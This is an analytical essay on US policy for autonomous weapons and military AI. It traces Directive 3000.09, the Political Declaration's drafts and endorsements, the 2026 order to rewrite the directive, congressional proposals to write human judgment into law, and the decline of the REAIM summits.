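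The Declaration's most quoted phrase also draws on both the "responsible" principle and the directive. Under the principle, personnel exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" in developing, deploying and using AI. The Declaration asked for "appropriate care, including appropriate levels of human judgment" in the same three activities. Its sentence follows the structure of the principle, but "appropriate levels of human judgment" comes from the directive, where it is part of a rule about weapon design and refers to judgment "over the use of force". The Declaration dropped that ending and applied the phrase to the conduct of personnel working with any military AI, which would include payroll software.

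The directive therefore shaped the clauses on senior oversight and training, the sentence on safety monitoring, and part of the clause on human judgment. More of the text comes from the AI principles than from the directive. *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (Depp, 2024) is nearly right that the first draft "essentially restated" existing US policy.

### From approval to oversight

The February Declaration leaves out much of the directive's procedure. The directive's senior review allows named officials to stop a weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The Declaration calls on states to have "senior officials oversee" the development and deployment of high-consequence military AI. It names no posts, requires no approval and lists nothing to check, so a government could arguably comply by briefing a deputy minister once a year.

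Steene and Jenks argue that the clause calls for more than the general supervision of a defence ministry. They note that it covers development and deployment but not use, which roughly matches the two moments at which the Pentagon holds its reviews. The text was meant for dozens of governments, so it could not have named American under secretaries, but it could have called for a decision and did not.

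The Declaration also lacks the directive's limits on the time and area of an engagement, which for autonomous weapons may be the larger loss.

The Declaration, however, is broader in scope than the directive because it covers the targeting software that the directive leaves out. Whether its oversight clause applies depends on how serious the consequences are, and Steene and Jenks confirm that "military AI capabilities" include systems that support commanders' decisions. A state that endorsed the Declaration ought to have senior officials overseeing targeting software, even when a person approves every strike.

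A Harpy-like munition running conventional software may not count as AI under the Declaration, which defines AI by tasks that "would otherwise require human intelligence". The answer depends on whether a government thinks that matching radar signals to a library is such a task.

### Was the revision timed for the summit?

The Pentagon probably did not revise the directive for the benefit of its audience in The Hague, although the two events were only three weeks apart. On 17 May 2022, nine months before the summit, Horowitz was already saying that it was an "opportune time" to look at the directive again, according to Air Force Times' *Time is now to reconsider autonomous weapons rules, Horowitz says* (2022). He gave the Pentagon's ten-year rule as the reason, in remarks that FedScoop's *Pentagon's autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp* also covered. His later account of the release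 is consistent with this.

It does not explain the exact date, which came two months after the ten-year deadline. Officials preparing a declaration on responsible AI would have had an obvious reason to want the Pentagon's policy updated first, but Horowitz did not mention the summit as a factor.

The Declaration also drew little from the revision. The 2012 directive already included senior approval and the human judgment standard, and the AI principles were three years old, so the United States could have presented a very similar text in The Hague without revising the directive.

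### The version that other states endorsed

For eight months no other government publicly endorsed the Declaration. The United States negotiated a new text and released it in November 2023, around the AI Safety Summit in Britain, together with the first endorsements. The drafters reduced the twelve principles to ten by deleting the nuclear clause and moving the one on further talks into a separate list of commitments. Kahn (2024), in *How the United States Can Set International Norms for Military Use*, described the principles as consolidated, but the drafters merged none of them.

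The text reproduced in AGORA's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023) no longer includes the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and says only that relevant personnel should exercise "appropriate care". Depp and Kahn both list changes between the versions but don't mention this one, and Steene and Jenks discuss the shortened paragraph without giving a reason for the cut. Removing the phrase may have made signing easier, because treaty supporters in Geneva had disputed this American formula for years, but that is a guess.

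The endorsing states accepted the concern behind the American standard without adopting the standard. The training clause still refers to "context-informed judgments", and the new version adds that training should reduce automation bias, which Steene and Jenks describe as agreeing "reflexively or thoughtlessly" with a system's recommendations. The United States had raised the same concern at the UN in 2018.

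The February text called for human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on the use of nuclear weapons, but a later version dropped the clause. Depp attributes its removal to the many signatories who thought that agreeing to constrain nuclear weapons would legitimise them. The removal did not change American policy, because the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review contains a similar commitment. Britain and France had also joined the United States in a statement using the same words, but the other endorsers took on no such obligation. Depp wanted Washington to pursue the commitment among the five permanent members of the Security Council instead, and Kahn also called for a separate agreement between nuclear powers.

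Depp judged the remaining changes to be improvements or "exceedingly minor", but this is too generous to the change on deactivation. Under the February text, states were to design their military AI so that people could disengage or deactivate a system that did not behave as intended. Under the November text, they were to adopt "appropriate safeguards", with deactivation as one example. Steene and Jenks defend this flexibility by arguing that the clause covers all military AI, so safeguards should be stricter where a failure could do more harm. That is reasonable for a payroll program, but for weapons the change replaced a design requirement with national discretion.

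The new version still includes the promise of continued talks among its commitments, so Depp was also mistaken in thinking that it had abandoned that promise. It did drop the instruction to consider how the guidelines apply to exports of military AI.

Other edits strengthened some parts of the text and weakened others. In February, the State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) opened by requiring that AI in armed conflict comply with humanitarian law. The November preamble extended this to all applicable international law. The November version also added a request that states consider how AI could help protect civilians. But measures that states were to apply "across the life cycle" of a system now applied only at "relevant stages".

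### Who signed

Vice President Kamala Harris announced the first endorsements on 1 November 2023. Steene and Jenks count 32 states, while Kahn and Depp count 31, apparently leaving out the United States. The total reached 47 later that month and 54 by the first meeting of endorsing states in March 2024, according to Akin's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). The latest count is 58, which Penn Global took from the State Department's website as of 27 November 2024.

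That is about as many governments as endorsed the Call to Action, but the two lists differ. China has endorsed only the Call, and Israel only the Declaration. Russia, Iran and North Korea have not endorsed the Declaration either, while Britain, Germany and Ukraine have.

The March meeting drew 161 participants from 60 countries and planned three working groups. By 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* described the Declaration's capacity-building work as "previously done".

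### Shared norms or a substitute for a treaty

American officials presented the Declaration as a practical code that armed forces could start using immediately. According to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), Jenkins spoke at the summit of "responsible speed", meaning that militaries should pursue the benefits of AI while attending to safety and the law of war. Horowitz called the Declaration a "set of strong norms". Steene and Jenks, though they wrote partly to promote it, called it "an important first step, but still only a first step".

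Kahn made the most developed case for the Political Declaration. She grouped it with Cold War confidence-building measures, such as the Washington–Moscow hotline and the 1972 agreement on incidents at sea, which lowered the risk that one side would misread the other. She argued that if states test their systems properly and explain how, fewer will malfunction and rivals will have less reason to mistake an accident for an attack. She also faulted the United States for not initially pressing other countries to adopt policies comparable to the directive.

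One weakness of the Cold War comparison is that the hotline and the incidents-at-sea agreement worked between adversaries, while neither China nor Russia has endorsed the Declaration. Better testing by the 58 endorsing states would still prevent some accidents, but they would learn nothing from it about Chinese or Russian systems. Depp wrote that talking only to governments that already agree is "simply writing down an existing norm". The Declaration also provides no way to check compliance. Endorsing states promise to release "appropriate information" on what they have done, and each state decides what is appropriate.

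Stop Killer Robots rejected the whole approach. Its *USA announces feeble Political Declaration* (2023) ranked the Declaration's commitments "among the weakest" that any state had proposed in the UN discussions. The campaign objected that the Declaration prohibits nothing, not even weapons that target people or that nobody can meaningfully control, and sets no limits on where or how long a weapon may operate. These criticisms are accurate and also apply to the November version. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023) was milder, calling the Declaration a "positive signal" but an inadequate response to the risks.

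The campaign also called the Declaration a step backwards for the United States, which had earlier joined five allies in a UN proposal recognising that some autonomous weapons must be prohibited. This charge has held up less well. In May 2023, three months after the summit, the United States and six other states proposed draft articles in Geneva that again covered prohibited weapons. The articles restated existing law and created no new ban, but the United States had not withdrawn its earlier position.

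Latin American and Caribbean states met in Costa Rica a week after the summit and called for a binding treaty. According to Just Security, Human Rights Watch saw the Dutch and American initiatives as starkly different from this. The worry was that a voluntary code would take the place of a law, and American policy gave grounds for it, since the United States opposed a binding agreement throughout. States do not have to choose between the Declaration and a treaty, however. The November text leaves talks in other forums unaffected, and Austria, which favours a ban on autonomous weapons and had declined to endorse the Call to Action, agreed to help chair the Declaration's working groups.

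## Whether the rules hold without a law or treaty

Neither Directive 3000.09 nor the Political Declaration is a law or a treaty. The Pentagon can replace the directive on its own authority, and a state that endorsed the Declaration breaks no legal obligation by ignoring it. Specialists disagree about how much that matters.

Defenders of internal rules and voluntary pledges argue first that these can be adopted quickly. The Pentagon had a policy on autonomous weapons in 2012, two years before states began discussing them at the UN in Geneva, and those talks had still not produced a treaty by the summer of 2026. The Geneva forum works by consensus, so one government can hold up the rest. A directive applies directly to the people who buy and test weapons. A programme manager who needs approval from three senior officials before formal development has to plan for it, whatever diplomats have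 agreed. Policy is also easier to amend. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that any policy on AI would be out of date within six months. Commanders also have reason to want such rules, because a weapon that picks the wrong target can kill their own troops.

Supporters of binding rules reply that governments are most tempted to loosen restrictions in wartime or an arms race, when an internal policy is easiest to set aside. The Deputy Secretary can waive the senior review for urgent military need, and outsiders may never learn how officials applied the policy. A treaty would also restrain the other states that joined, so each would have less reason to fear that its caution helped a rival. States can leave treaties too, as Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states did in 2025 and early 2026 when they left the convention banning anti-personnel landmines. But they had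 to do so openly, with votes in parliament and six months' notice.

### The record of the senior review

If the directive changes what the Pentagon does, the senior review should be the easiest place to see it. In March 2019 the department said that no weapon had yet been required to undergo one. After the 2023 revision, officials stopped saying whether any had. *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* reports that DefenseScoop asked several of them over several months that year. Horowitz, then still at the Pentagon, said there were "lots of conversations" about different systems but would not discuss any one of them. In September a spokesperson also refused to answer and gave no reason.

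The most informative reply came in August 2023, when an unnamed Pentagon expert on autonomy said that the department had "started that process" and suggested that the details were classified. Some kind of review was therefore probably under way by then, but one anonymous remark is not enough to establish that a weapon reached the three senior officials, let alone that they rejected one.

In a March 2026 primer, the Congressional Research Service wrote that senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States had or was developing lethal autonomous weapons. It mentioned no completed review. That July, Tan wrote in Just Security that he knew of no reports that American forces had deployed an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, but that he had found no official denial either. He named one project that might eventually produce such a weapon, Whiplash, which aims to build armed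 jet skis.

The lack of public information about the review is hard to use as evidence for or against the rules holding. The public would see no more than it does now if the review had discouraged reckless proposals, if engineers had kept a person choosing the targets to avoid the review, or if the Pentagon had approved a dozen weapons without announcing it.

Each of the last three annual defence acts has required the Pentagon to tell Congress more. The act for fiscal year 2024 gives the Secretary 30 days to notify the defence committees of any change to the directive and explain why. The 2025 act requires a yearly report, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The 2026 act added notice of waivers, which *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) describes in detail. The Pentagon must send each notice within 30 days, unclassified apart from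 an optional annex, and describe the weapon, the reason for the waiver and its expected duration.

These provisions are already law, so the Pentagon cannot remove them by rewriting its policy. They require it to disclose its decisions to congressional committees, but not to the public, and they do not limit what it can decide. Basumallik and colleagues also found that the Pentagon has no duty to tell Congress when a waiver lasts longer than expected, and that an old waiver might not appear in later annual reports.

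The AI Ethical Principles, which the senior officials must apply when they review any weapon that uses AI, offer better evidence of how well internal policy is carried out. In 2022 the Pentagon set itself 64 tasks to put the principles into practice. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, found 29 of them unfinished in April 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026). About 55 percent were therefore complete, against a target of 76 percent for fiscal year 2025. The division responsible for the work had filled three of its ten posts, and the main working-level council coordinating it had gone months without meeting. The office in charge had counted finished tasks without measuring whether they made any AI system more trustworthy.

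The audit shows that a policy can stay in force without the staff needed to carry it out. It did not examine the senior review, and it does not show that any weapon skipped a check. The Pentagon's latest budget request would also cut the office that oversees operational testing by two-thirds, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). The directive relies heavily on realistic testing, so a cut of that size could weaken it even if its text stayed the same.

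### The order to rewrite the directive

President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* on 5 June 2026. It gave the Secretary of Defense 90 days to issue an updated directive and ordered a review of the new text every year, whereas the 2012 version had lasted a decade.

The memorandum gives only general instructions about the new directive's content. The directive must respect the chain of command and "operational authorities", and it must fit a wider policy of adopting AI faster. That policy also requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and "controllable", meaning that people can monitor and correct it. The memorandum never mentions human judgment over the use of force, so the Pentagon could comply whether it kept or deleted the directive's central phrase.

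The 90 days ended on 3 September 2026. No new version was publicly known by early December, so the January 2023 text still appears to be in force.

Reactions to the memorandum depended more on trust in those who would carry it out than on its wording. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) interpreted it as a decisive shift from putting governance first to putting adoption first. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, said it "pays lip service" to constitutional rights. Hegseth had given such critics some grounds in January by issuing an AI strategy memo that said "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

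The most specific objections came from Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine Corps veteran. In a letter to Hegseth on 12 June, Gallego (2026) asked what would protect American troops and allies if the update sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited the judgment of commanders and operators. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) quoted his main argument, which is more about military interest than ethics. He argued that an accident that killed allied soldiers or local civilians could lead a host country to withdraw basing or overflight rights. An adversary would know this and might trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an accident. Gallego asked for answers by 26 June, and had not heard from Hegseth's office when he spoke to NOTUS in mid-June.

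Horowitz was calmer, although the order would replace his own work. He and Nguyen, both former officials, assessed the memorandum separately for the Council on Foreign Relations in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Horowitz saw "more continuity than change" in it. He thought updating the directive made sense given the pace of the technology, and hoped the Pentagon would make the text easier for the public to understand. He told NOTUS that he was not especially worried about the revision because he trusted the military to put reliability first. But he wrote that everything depended on the substance of the update, which nobody outside had seen, and that parts of the administration might not feel bound by rules Congress set.

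Although he defended internal policy, he then said that Congress could make a difference by putting the human role in decisions about force into law. He had confidence in the armed forces, but he evidently did not want to leave this point to whoever next revises the directive.

The episode partly supports both sides. The president started the rewrite with one signature, without needing a vote or having to consult anyone outside the government. But the 2023 text has so far outlasted the administration that wrote it and, apparently, the deadline for replacing it.

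### What Congress might write into law

In April 2026 the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* listed the options open to lawmakers. They could put the directive's requirements into law, demand more notifications, or refuse money for particular weapons or uses of AI. Just Security counted five senators who introduced military AI bills in May and June. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill for fiscal year 2027, with a section on autonomous weapons based largely on a bill from the Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons. The committee's Republican majority accepted the section into the base text.

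As Liang describes it, the draft would require the Pentagon to ensure that personnel exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", the directive's own phrase. It then adds requirements for the weapons themselves:

- operators must be able to supervise them;
- there must be a way to intervene or stop an engagement;
- fail-safe mechanisms must allow manual control;
- the people in charge must receive enough data to monitor them;
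- the system must keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets;
- they must operate within international law, the rules of engagement and Pentagon policy.

The draft would also require the senior review by law, set testing criteria, and create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

Read literally, the list is stricter than the directive, which allows some weapons to operate without anyone able to intervene. An operator could hardly supervise or manually control a loitering munition that keeps searching for targets after jamming has cut its link, and the Congressional Research Service gives fighting without reliable communications as the main use for such weapons. The list's effect on them would depend largely on whether a munition complies if an operator can supervise it only while the link works.

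The record-keeping rule may matter more in practice, because records of why a weapon selected its target would let investigators reconstruct an attack and compare it with what the commander intended. The draft still does not specify what counts as adequate judgment, as NOTUS pointed out.

The draft would not satisfy the campaigners either, because the committee broadly endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The draft does ban the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, which would put into American law part of what was cut from the Declaration in November 2023. The committee left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on AI in nuclear targeting.

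The House Armed Services Committee's version gave the Pentagon more freedom. It would order a new policy within a year of enactment, including procedures to identify which commanders or operators are responsible for authorising, supervising and ending a use of force. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, it would also extend the directive to mission planning, which Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called a "big change". That would cover some of the targeting software that the directive now omits. The Senate draft would instead forbid the military to plan attacks with AI unless people exercise appropriate judgment.

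Putting the directive into law would not necessarily end the Pentagon's power to set it aside. Basumallik and colleagues note that the Senate text does not directly address the waiver, so it is unclear whether the Deputy Secretary could still grant one. They would consider keeping some power to deviate, and suggest that strict rules could expire after one or two years so that Congress has to review them. Expiry dates would address the objection that statutes become outdated, but the protection would lapse if Congress failed to act. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, wants lawmakers to adopt the Pentagon's revised rules once they appear. For anyone who fears the revision, the drawback is that Congress would be making permanent whatever the Pentagon had decided.

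None of this was law at the start of autumn. The Senate committee reported its bill, *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), on 15 June, and the two chambers would have to reconcile their texts before final passage. On 22 October, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, to include strong safeguards in the final act.

On 30 September, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command that would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that it is due to start operating by October 2027. A new combatant command needs authority from Congress, but the planners wrote that without legislation the Secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". The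 number of weapons that might need senior review is likely to grow while the rules for reviewing them are in doubt.

### The fate of the voluntary pledges

The diplomatic effort has fared worse than the directive. Work on the Political Declaration stopped after the change of administration in January 2025. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service was still using the November 2024 count of endorsing states.

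The REAIM summits continued without American leadership and later lost American support. At Seoul in September 2024, the United States endorsed a "Blueprint for Action" that included a commitment to human control over nuclear weapons decisions, which the Declaration had dropped ten months earlier. China attended but did not endorse it. At A Coruña, in Spain, both countries declined to join the outcome document. Reuters reported that only 35 of the 85 states present had joined, including Britain, Germany and Ukraine.

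| Summit | States endorsing, with date of count | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | 57 in one count; "more than 60" according to the Dutch foreign minister, 16 February 2023 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | About 60, 10 September 2024 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 35, 5 February 2026 | No | No |

The lists stayed open after each summit, so later totals may be higher. But late signatures do not explain the drop between Seoul and A Coruña, because both figures date from the close of each summit. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described governments as facing a prisoner's dilemma, in which each wants responsible limits but fears restricting itself while its rivals do not.

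Supporters of a treaty predicted this kind of failure. The United States, which had designed the Declaration and recruited its members, could let the work lapse without announcing a withdrawal or explaining itself. The senior review remained in force over the same period, most likely because it is part of how the Pentagon buys weapons and ending it would take a decision, whereas the Declaration needed diplomats to keep calling meetings. Endorsing states may also have kept their promises at home, but outsiders cannot tell without inspections.

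Efforts to negotiate a treaty have produced little so far. The UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding instrument by 2026, but the expert group in Geneva ended its first session of that year on 6 March with states still sharply divided, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). Several states wanted a legal duty of "context-appropriate human judgment and control" at every stage of a weapon's life, which combines the American term, "judgment", with the campaigners' term, "control". The group's task was to prepare recommendations for a review conference in November 2026.

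The United States does not support a ban, and the consensus rule lets it block one in that forum. Treaty supporters could negotiate elsewhere, as they did over landmines, and accept that the largest military powers might stay out. Such a treaty could restrain the states that joined and put some pressure on the rest, but the Pentagon and Congress would still set the rules for American weapons.
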